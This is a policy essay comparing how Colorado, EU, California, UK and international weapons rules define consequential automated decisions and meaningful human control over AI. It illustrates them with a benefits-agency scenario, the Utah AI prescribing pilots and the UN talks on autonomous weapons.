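Forman, Glasser and Shah report in *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* that Governor Jared Polis signed the state's first AI act on 17 May 2024 while urging legislators to "significantly improve" it. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, someone obtains education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

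The act applied when an AI system made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in it, meaning that the system's output assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Organisations that used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and, with exceptions for some small employers, assess each system's impact every year. They also had to offer an appeal against adverse decisions, with human review "if technically feasible".

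The act never took effect. Its start had already been delayed from February to June 2026 when Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry had feared the 2024 act would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state. The act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in an interview for CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

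The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law. The new list drops legal services and limits employment to employer-employee relationships, which leaves out independent contractors.

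SB 26-189 covers any decision that relates to someone's access to a listed domain, their eligibility or selection for it, or their pay, but excludes "low-stakes or routine" decisions. It does not require a "similarly significant" effect. The most useful rights arise only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or a materially worse price.

An AI system must now "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision. Suppose a landlord's software recommends rejecting an applicant, and the landlord, who already knows about her unpaid rent, rejects her. The recommendation meets the 2024 test because it was capable of altering the outcome. Under the 2026 test, the landlord can argue that it changed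 nothing, and the applicant can reply that the act lists recommending as a way of affecting an outcome. The wording supports both readings, and the act allows the attorney general to clarify it by rule.

After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to explain the AI's role. The person can have factual errors in their data corrected and can ask for human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". This requirement is weaker than the one in the 2024 act, which required review where "technically feasible". It is nearly always technically feasible for someone to read a file, but a company can easily say that doing so costs too much.

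The Colorado General Assembly's new act covers less than its list of domains suggests. Health care is on the list, but later sections exempt most hospitals, clinics and health plans except when they act as employers. Insurance is also listed, but insurers subject to a separate state law on algorithms count as compliant. The act also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. The 2024 act exempted anti-fraud tools too, but not when they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The new exclusion has no such condition, so a lender that rejects people using a fraud score has a good argument that it owes them nothing under the new act.

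Businesses and consumer groups both remain dissatisfied. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that software could count as a material influence under the state's draft rules when a trained reviewer merely reaches the same conclusion. The Chamber also wants at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups have also complained about the short timetable.

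The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the draft rules as a step forward but warned that companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Enforcement is also a concern. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, and legislators budgeted for 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

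The Chamber's point about reviewers is fair, because a reviewer can agree with software without relying on it. But an applicant cannot see how a reviewer reached a conclusion, so she would almost always lose if she had to prove that the software changed the result.

### The laws side by side

| | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, Annex III | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Any | Particular uses in eight areas | Seven areas, with large exemptions |
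| Effect threshold | Legal or similarly significant effect | Significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Relates to access, eligibility, selection or pay, and is not low-stakes or routine |
| Influence threshold | "Solely" automated | Exempt if no material influence, unless the system profiles people | "Materially influence" |
| What follows | A ban with three exceptions | Human oversight and other duties for makers and users | Notice, then explanation, correction and human review after an adverse outcome |
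| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose first that the benefits agency is in an EU country. Refusing or granting a benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies if the decision is "solely" automated. The agency will point to its two officers as evidence that it is not. If a regulator finds that 84 seconds and a signature do not count as real involvement, Article 22 applies, and the agency needs an exception. Its government can create one by passing a law that authorises the automation and contains suitable safeguards.

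The two officers make much less difference under the AI Act. Annex III lists eligibility for public benefits, and a system that evaluates each claimant's finances or health is profiling, so it is high-risk no matter how many people sign its drafts. The agency would have to arrange human oversight, but not before December 2027.

If the agency were in Colorado, all three of the act's conditions would seem to hold. Public benefits are a listed domain, a refusal is an adverse outcome, and the system ranks claims and recommends answers, which goes beyond the act's exclusion for tools that people use solely to draft or organise information for human review. However, the duties fall on a "deployer", which the Colorado General Assembly defined as "a person doing business in Colorado". A state agency can argue that it isn't doing business, but a private contractor that ran the system for the agency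 could hardly say the same. A claimant's rights might therefore depend on whether the state had outsourced the work.

If the act does apply, the agency has to offer human review only after a refusal, and only to people who ask for it. Suppose 360 people ask each month and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 180 of the officers' 280 hours, leaving 30 seconds for each first decision. But nothing in SB 26-189 would stop the agency from no longer having officers sign first decisions and using them only for reviews. With all 280 hours, they could spend half an hour on each of 560 contested refusals. That might protect claimants better than spending 84 seconds on every file, as long as people the system wrongly refuses know they can ask for a review and have the energy to do so.

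### Uses that nobody listed

Drafters can only list uses they have thought of. Suppose the agency puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify. She never applies, so the agency never makes a decision about her, but she loses as much as if it had refused her. Colorado's act excludes chatbots that give information or make referrals if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids using their output for such decisions.

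The drafters' best reply is that they can amend the list. Amendment works better for new uses in a listed field than for new fields. The Commission can add a use to Annex III only within the eight areas, and a ninth area would need new legislation. Colorado's attorney general can clarify terms but cannot add a domain. Article 22 avoids the problem by having no list, but this leaves organisations less sure what it covers.

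A list also gives less certainty than it may seem to when a company works in several places. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. The same hiring tool could be covered in one state but not the other.

### Tools too simple to matter

Businesses make the opposite complaint, that lists of domains cover software nobody worries about. For example, a spreadsheet that adds up a claimant's income helps to decide a benefit claim. Drafters have responded by adding exclusions. Colorado's act exempts calculators, databases and spell-checkers, as well as spreadsheets that use no machine learning and require human analysis.

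Crenshaw asks Colorado to go further and exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an eligibility check with an income limit, because they exercise no discretion. The argument has some merit. If a legislature sets the limit and the software only compares two numbers, people have made the important choice. The recitals of the AI Act treat systems that only carry out rules written by humans similarly, while Article 22 covers any automated processing, however simple. But a claimant turned down because the agency recorded her income wrongly needs an officer who can correct it, regardless of how complex the software is.

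### Decisions about everyone

The most serious gap concerns decisions that affect a whole population. Suppose a ministry asks an AI model to recommend next year's benefit rates and adopts its proposal to cut the weekly payment by €3. If 100,000 people receive the benefit, together they lose €15.6 million a year. Article 22 applies only to decisions that affect a particular person, and Colorado's act only to decisions "about a consumer". Annex III covers systems that judge individual claimants' eligibility, but probably not one that recommends a rate for all of them. These rules miss the decision to run the agency with two officers for the same reason, even if a model recommended it.

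Drafters can reply that these laws were never meant to control general policy, which is the job of legislatures, budgets and elections. An identifiable victim also makes enforcement easier, because that person has a reason to complain and a specific case file to cite. Some of the laws do address more than individual cases. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and Colorado's 2024 act required annual assessments of each system for discrimination. SB 26-189 requires no such assessments, so Colorado now relies mainly on individuals noticing that something has gone wrong.

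The reply also assumes that ministers and legislators still use their own judgement on general policy. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they too come to rely on AI for that judgement. A minister who adopts whatever rate the model recommends has given up more authority than an officer who signs a single claim unread.

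## The case for defining the quality of human control

A minister who adopts a model's rate and an officer who signs a claim without reading it both have the legal power to decide, but neither really uses it. People who want the norm to define the quality of human control see this as the main problem. A ban on machine refusals or a list of domains specifies where an agency needs a person, but that person protects nobody unless she knows enough to disagree with the machine, has time to do so and can change the result. Supporters of this approach would write these conditions into the norm as a process standard.

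Supporters of a process standard can also argue that it will last longer than a list of decisions. Companies keep finding new uses for AI, but what a person needs to make a decision changes slowly. The standard also covers decisions that the lists miss, since a minister who sets benefit rates needs information and time as much as an officer does.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A company's board may have the right to reject a project, but if only the engineers understand it, the board will usually approve what they propose, so the engineers have real authority.

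In the model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some of the projects would be very bad, so neither wants to choose blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. His favourite is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice suits her. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because *αB* is better than nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

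*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *αB* − the cost of her investigation.

The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though she could overrule him every time.

The superior gains (1 − *αe*) × *B* from becoming informed, so she has less reason to investigate when the subordinate is well informed and wants much the same things as she does. Suppose *B* is 100 and the subordinate always has a proposal, so *e* is 1. She gains 10 from becoming informed if *α* is 0.9, but only 1 if *α* is 0.99. She also investigates less when she has many subordinates or the decision is urgent.

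In the benefits agency, the officers are the superiors and the AI is the subordinate. The AI drafts an answer to every claim, so *e* is about 1. If an officer needs ten minutes with a file to become informed, the two officers can do this for 14% of the claims, so *E* is 0.14. The officers have formal authority over every claim, but the AI then has real authority over 86% of them.

Improving the AI is enough to reduce the officers' real authority. Suppose 10% of its drafts are wrong, and an officer always notices the error when she reads the file. She finds one error for every 100 minutes of reading. If only 1% of the drafts are wrong, each error takes her 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. A manager on a tight budget will see little reason to pay for that, although the AI would still get 120 claims a month wrong. This loss of authority is probably the best argument for a norm that explicitly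 protects it.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a firm can gain by giving its managers too much to supervise, because subordinates have more reason to look for good projects when they expect to be overruled less often. The agency can't expect this benefit, because drafting software does not work harder when the officers are too busy to overrule it.

A superior who has not investigated can still use her authority if the subordinate has evidence that she can check easily. In one variant of the model, she approves a project only after he has shown that it would not harm her. The agency could likewise require each draft refusal to show the payslip that puts the claimant over the income limit. An officer might be able to check that in 84 seconds, although she would still miss anything the AI had left out.

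### Tracking and tracing

Some philosophers define human control without requiring a person to approve each action. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

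Suppose a woman files her claim late because she was in hospital, and any officer at the agency would accept that excuse. An AI that ignores the hospital's letter fails the tracking condition even if an officer signs the refusal, while one that takes the letter into account passes in this case even if no officer sees the claim. The tracing condition fails if the officers assume their manager knows how the AI treats late claims, while the manager assumes the supplier knows.

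This account explains why a signature can mean so little, but an inspector would struggle to apply it. People in the same organisation have different reasons, and the system cannot respond to all of them. The finance department may want to save money while the officers want to give claimants the benefit of the doubt. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) suggested ordering reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. In a partly automated car, the driver's intention to overtake is close to the car's behaviour, the plan to get home is further away, and society's interest in safe roads is further still. The ordering helps designers work out whose reasons a car is responding to, but they still have to decide whose reasons should prevail.

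Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) turned the conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. First, people should specify the situations in which the system may morally operate, and the system should stay within them. Second, people and the system should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. Third, the people responsible should have enough ability and authority to meet that responsibility. Fourth, each of the system's actions should be linked to a person who knows they are responsible for it. The agency falls short most clearly on ability, because its officers answer for every decision but have time to examine only about one in seven.

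### Three legal tests

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) define as the tendency to over-rely on an AI's output.

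Article 14 mainly concerns what overseers can do. An agency could buy software with a clear display, an override button and a warning about automation bias, and still give its officers 84 seconds per claim. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could argue that two officers have too little support for 12,000 claims, but neither article sets a numerical standard.

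Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. However, this requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

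The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates businesses that use technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes a three-part test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The employment-law firm Littler points out that if a reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules for automated decisions.

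The rules became narrower during drafting. An earlier CPPA version also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, which could have included software that ranks job applicants for a manager who then reads every file. Faegre Drinker reports that the agency simplified the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. The agency also removed explicit references to AI, which led one commenter to worry that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim an exemption. The CPPA replied that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions. That answer is convincing, but dropping "facilitate" was a bigger concession. A business can now avoid the duties for automated decisions through human review, so it matters much more whether its reviewers really analyse anything.

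The UK amended its version of the GDPR in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions on automated decisions, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

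*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance published in March 2026 by the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what "meaningful" human involvement requires. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also have suitable training and take the relevant data into account. She has to do this for every decision before the organisation applies it, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should keep a record of her involvement.

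The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, allow a designer to be the responsible person. Their account seems better suited to deciding whom to blame for a faulty system, while the ICO's is better for a claimant who wants to know whether anyone considered her case.

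None of these tests sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload. The agency's officers could be well trained and have full authority, and still sign most claims without reading them. The ICO's guidance comes closest to addressing this, since an officer cannot take into account a file she has not opened. Decisions on unread files would therefore count as automated in the UK, and claimants would be entitled to the safeguards.

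### The Red Cross's limits on weapons

No one can review each strike by an autonomous weapon, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a different kind of control. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors search for anything that matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC argues that the law of war still requires human commanders and combatants to determine whether each attack is lawful. They can do this only if they can roughly foresee what the weapon will encounter.

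The ICRC (2026) therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use. Armed forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and people would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

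Limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose a weapon searches 4 square kilometres for 20 minutes, and one unexpected vehicle enters each square kilometre every ten hours. The commander should expect about 0.13 such vehicles during the operation. If the weapon searches 100 square kilometres for 12 hours, she should expect 120, or 900 times as many. She knows far less about what her order will lead to in the second case, though she may have given it with the same care.

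Many armed forces already observe similar limits. According to the ICRC, they generally use such weapons against military objects like incoming missiles, mostly where there are no civilians, and an operator can intervene in almost all cases. Mines are the exception. But the ICRC warns that swarms and more offensive uses could erode current practice. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests designing weapons to work at human speed so that operators have time to intervene. A government that expects its enemy's weapons to be faster will be reluctant to agree to this. States have been discussing a negotiating text at the UN, and on 18 November 2026 the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned them to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

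The same approach could work outside war. An agency could let an AI approve small, short-term payments within a fixed budget, so that the officer who authorised it would know the most it could wrongly pay out.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

An AI prescribing pilot in Utah shows how much these definitions differ. On 5 October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

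During the first 100 prescriptions, a physician who examines each patient's information and feels free to refuse has real authority and would meet all of the legal tests.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, human control would end at the 101st prescription, because the patient receives it before anyone reviews it. The pilot could still go ahead in the UK, but because the AI uses health data, Nolla would have to meet stricter conditions, such as getting each patient's explicit consent. California's test would probably lead to the same conclusion about control, but its wording is less definite about timing, so Nolla could argue that a physician who can cancel a prescription the next day still has authority to change the decision.

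Article 14 could allow oversight to continue through all three stages. It calls for measures proportionate to the risk, and an acne cream is usually less risky than most medicines. A physician who monitors the system, reverses bad prescriptions and can shut it down may be overseeing it effectively without approving anything in advance. It is harder to argue that her oversight is effective once she sees only a weekly sample.

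Aghion and Tirole's model has a version of the middle stage, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate can start a project without permission, and the superior can stop it later at some cost. She will stop it only if letting it continue would be worse. A physician might cancel an unsafe prescription but leave one that was her second choice, so she keeps real authority only over serious mistakes.

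The tracking and tracing conditions do not depend on any of the stages. An AI that ignores a patient's pregnancy fails the tracking condition at the first prescription, even if a physician signs it. People may still be in control at the thousandth prescription if the AI responds to everything a good dermatologist would consider and someone at Nolla understands the AI and accepts responsibility.

| Definition | What it requires | Where control ends in Utah |
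|---|---|---|
| Real authority | A person who is informed and can overrule the AI | Weakens after 100, mostly gone after 500 |
| Tracking and tracing | A system that responds to human reasons, and someone who understands it and is responsible | At no fixed stage |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to understand, override and stop the system | Possibly never, but doubtful after 500 |
| California | A reviewer who understands and analyses the output and can change the decision | Probably after 100 |
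| UK draft guidance | Informed review of every decision before it takes effect | After 100 |
| Red Cross limits, by analogy | Narrow limits on use, with supervision and timely intervention | Doubtful after 500 |

The Red Cross's approach fits the pilot surprisingly well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to twelve months and lets Nolla use the state's exemption only for the services in its proposal. These limits remain when the physicians become less involved, but there is much less supervision.

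Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and one in 100 is unsuitable for the patient. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one unsuitable prescription is about 18%. Over ten weeks it rises to about 87%, but by then about 20 patients have received an unsuitable treatment, and the physician will typically have seen only two of their cases. Checking a sample can reveal a fault in the system, which the physician can then have corrected, but it doesn't help most of the patients already affected.

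The definitions differ partly because they concern different kinds of control. The ICO's guidance concerns whether a person decided the individual case, while Article 14 mostly concerns whether people control the system that decides. Control of the system may well be enough for decisions about acne creams, but a claimant who has lost her income has a stronger reason to want a person to decide her case. A norm should therefore specify which kind of control it requires for which decisions.

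Utah's defence of an earlier pilot blurred this distinction. In January 2026 the state agreed to let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about the agreement, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) understood the board to be worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The first safeguard the department cited in its reply was that physicians were approving every renewal in phase one. This was a good answer about phase one, but under the plan physicians would later stop approving each renewal.

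Utah also prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm that its AI's output causes. This gives the company a financial reason to monitor the later stages carefully, but it does not put a physician in charge of them.

### Cost, paperwork and better judgement

Proper review is expensive. The agency would need 2,000 officer hours a month to spend ten minutes on each file, or fifteen officers instead of two. Littler warns that the human involvement California requires may not be practical in some situations. The National Law Review expects the work to fall on fairly senior staff, since reviewers need explicit authority to change decisions.

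Supporters can reply that neither California nor the UK forces an organisation to hire these people. An organisation that cannot afford them can admit that a machine decides and provide the safeguards for automated decisions. That is more honest than employing two officers to sign everything. But this option means that these laws mostly determine what an organisation may call a human decision. A norm that people must hold authority over benefit refusals would have to go further and forbid the agency from automating those refusals, whatever the cost.

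Organisations can also meet a process standard on paper. A training certificate shows that a reviewer should understand the software, and a job description gives her authority to overrule it, but neither shows that she thought about a particular claim. The ICO wants a record of how the person was involved, but software could easily fill that in too. In a May impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

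A cap on caseloads would help. An officer who works seven hours a day can spend ten minutes on each of 42 files. A regulator could treat decisions as automated if the agency's logs showed that an officer regularly signed many more than that in a day. The cap would be crude, because some claims take two minutes and others an hour, but it would catch an office that gives each officer 6,000 claims a month. Experiments on human reviewers can help show whether officers with enough time catch the errors.

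The hardest objection is that human control may lead to worse decisions. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists consistency among the benefits of automation, because software can reduce the variation between human decision-makers. Suppose an AI drafts decisions on 1,000 claims and gets 970 right. An officer reviews them all, corrects 15 of the 30 mistakes, and wrongly changes 4% of the correct drafts, or about 39, which leaves 946 claims decided correctly. The officer had real authority, but claimants would on average have been better off if she had approved every draft without reading it.

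The definitions here require that an officer be able to overrule the AI, but they don't require her to do so. If she learns that her corrections do more harm than good, she could decide to intervene only when she has information the AI lacks, such as from a phone call from the claimant. Officers could also concentrate on appeals, or on the rules the AI applies. People also have to settle what counts as a right answer when, say, a claimant's excuse is unusual, so accuracy is not the only consideration.

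These replies work as long as the officers can still judge when to defer. Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to keep the decisions they know well from experience. Officers who read fewer files gain less of that experience, so each year the agency has a better argument for leaving the next decision to the AI.

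## The case for leaving the wording open

Six definitions of human control led to conflicting conclusions about one prescribing pilot in Utah, and a drafter who picks any of them will lose the support of some people who prefer another. Some drafters therefore deliberately write "appropriate" or "meaningful" and expect governments, officials and courts to work out what the word requires as cases arise. They think a vague norm that everyone accepts is better than a precise one that half the parties refuse to sign. They also argue that nobody knows enough about the AI systems of 2036 to write good rules for them now.

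### Agreement among people who disagree

Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True (2012), in *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms*, argue that norms often spread because they are vague. They studied two norms the UN promoted: a balance of women and men in decision-making, and "gender mainstreaming", which means considering how every policy affects women and men. Governments with very different aims could adopt these norms because each could decide for itself what they meant. Krook and True think a norm keeps developing after it is adopted, as supporters argue over its meaning and the norms around it change.

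Vagueness is most useful where every party has a veto. If ten hesitant governments each have a 90% chance of accepting a precise text, and they decide independently, all ten accept it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If vaguer wording raises each government's chance to 99%, the text passes about 90% of the time. Real delegations adopt each other's objections, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a drafter who needs every government's consent still has a strong reason to avoid any detail that one of them dislikes.

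Critics can also use a vague promise against the government that made it. A minister who has promised "appropriate human judgement" has to explain why two officers with 84 seconds for each claim are appropriate, a question the minister could ignore if they had promised nothing. But Krook and True also recognise that governments can use a vague norm for purposes its first supporters never intended.

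### Giving a norm meaning by arguing about it

In *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), the political scientist Antje Wiener argues that disputes about a norm's meaning can make the norm more legitimate. Wiener distinguishes three types of norm by how general they are. Fundamental norms, such as the rule of law, are broad and widely accepted in principle. Standardised procedures tell people exactly what to do. Organising principles lie between the two, and people develop them in practice by arguing about what a fundamental norm means for a specific problem.

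On Wiener's account, "humans must control weapons" is a fundamental norm, and a rule that a weapon may search for targets for only twenty minutes is a standardised procedure. A phrase like "appropriate human judgement" could be the start of an organising principle. However, Wiener requires that the people a norm affects have regular access to the argument over its meaning. Without it, the most powerful parties can settle the meaning among themselves.

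Anette Stimmer (2019), in *Beyond Internalization*, names four ways such arguments can end, depending on whether the parties agree on the norm that justifies an action and whether they agree on the action itself. A dispute about whether drone swarms need a recall switch can illustrate them.

| Outcome | Same justification? | Same action? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clarification | Yes | Yes | Both governments fit the switch because they think human control requires it |
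| Norm recognition | Yes | No | Both accept human control, but only one thinks it requires a switch |
| Norm neglect | No | Yes | Both fit the switch, one for human control and the other to save expensive drones |
| Norm impasse | No | No | They agree on neither |

Open wording makes recognition fairly easy to reach. Its supporters also need a reason to expect that clarification will follow.

### When it is cheaper to decide later

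Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards gives a reason to wait before settling the wording. Whoever writes a detailed rule must work out answers for situations that may never arise, whereas an adjudicator applying a standard decides only the cases that do arise. Rules are therefore more worthwhile for conduct that is common and fairly uniform, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

Let a rule take *R* hours to write and *r* hours to apply to each case, and let a standard take *S* and *s* hours. The rule becomes cheaper after

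(*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*) cases.

If a rule takes 400 hours to write and one hour to apply, and a standard takes 40 hours to write and ten to apply, the rule takes less time overall after 40 cases. A ministry that reviews five new weapons a year would need eight years to reach that number. If new technology made the rule useless after five years, the ministry would have spent 425 hours on it, compared with 290 on the standard. But the benefits agency, with its 12,000 claims a month, would reach 40 cases in its first half-hour. On these invented figures, open wording seems to suit new weapons much better than routine administrative decisions.

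The calculation leaves out people who have to act before anyone has interpreted the standard and who may guess wrong about what it requires. It also assumes that an adjudicator will eventually decide what the standard means. Once a court does and other courts follow it, the standard becomes more like a rule. If nobody ever decides, the parties avoid the work of writing a rule but never get the benefit of having one.

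### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known example of open wording is in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on which OpenAI's weapons clause depends. The Pentagon adopted the wording in 2012 and kept it when it revised the directive in January 2023, although AI had changed greatly in those ten years.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the US government argued that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of a single weapon. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have seconds to react, while a commander planning a strike on a bridge may have days.

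The paper also explained why the United States preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator could control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise almost no judgment if she just pressed a button whenever the machine recommended a strike. This is the problem of nominal review, and the American point is a good one. Conversely, a pilot who fires a homing missile has no control over it afterwards but may have thought carefully before firing.

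The directive adds more definite requirements to its open phrase. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and they must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. These officials therefore have to decide what "appropriate" means for a particular weapon. They may do this well, but other governments and the public can rarely see what they decided.

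### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks are the hardest test of open wording, because they have no equivalent of those senior reviewers. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that the parties told a group of government experts in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instruction's open wording allowed Austria, which wants a treaty, and Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, to work on the same draft for three years.

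Campaigners began calling for "meaningful human control" in about 2013, and many governments took up the phrase. *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's draft of 18 December, instead called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sweden later told the group that this wording was already a compromise for many states.

The December phrase was vague, but the measures listed under it were specific. States were to keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, and limit its types of target, its duration, its area and the number of attacks it could make by itself. They were also to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that either people could deactivate it in time or it could disable itself. Pairing a vague phrase with specific measures is probably the best form of open wording, because governments could disagree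 about what "context-appropriate" meant and still know roughly what they were expected to do.

In March 2026 the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations thought this wording was too weak to protect civilians or uphold international law. "Care" describes an attitude, so a commander could carefully launch a weapon that nobody could then stop. Belgium warned the group against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

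| Date | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2013 | "meaningful human control" | Campaigners' phrase, widely supported in the talks |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Chair's draft |
| March 2026 | "good faith human judgement and care" | American proposal, which many delegations opposed |
| 4 September 2026 | "control and human judgement" | Report adopted by consensus |

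### Why the order of the words mattered

In "human judgement and control", most readers take "human" to describe both nouns. In "control and human judgement", it describes only the second.

Pakistan explained the difference between "judgement" and "control" in September 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision, for instance by stopping an attack. If only judgement has to be human, a commander could judge a mission lawful on Monday and leave software to control the weapon for the rest of the week.

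The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed the new word order before the final session. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 1 September, he said several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". He offered the change in a package with a second sentence, which would specify that human beings exercise the control directly or indirectly, provided they have determined that the attack will comply with the law of war.

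The United States welcomed the new order. Its delegate said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that automated controls had put human judgements into effect for decades. This is true of many weapons. For example, a missile that destroys itself after losing its target carries out a decision a person made earlier. The American delegation, whose own policy relies on the word "appropriate", had objected to "context-appropriate" unless the group spelled out what it meant.

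Portugal replied that readers could take the new phrase to mean control "without a human in the loop". Ireland accepted that control could be indirect but wanted the text to require that people keep both their judgement and the ability to act on it "throughout the operation of the system". Otherwise, one decision before launch could substitute for human judgement indefinitely. The Irish wording did not demand constant direct control, so it would have kept much of the flexibility the Americans wanted while still forbidding a weapon that no one could influence for a week.

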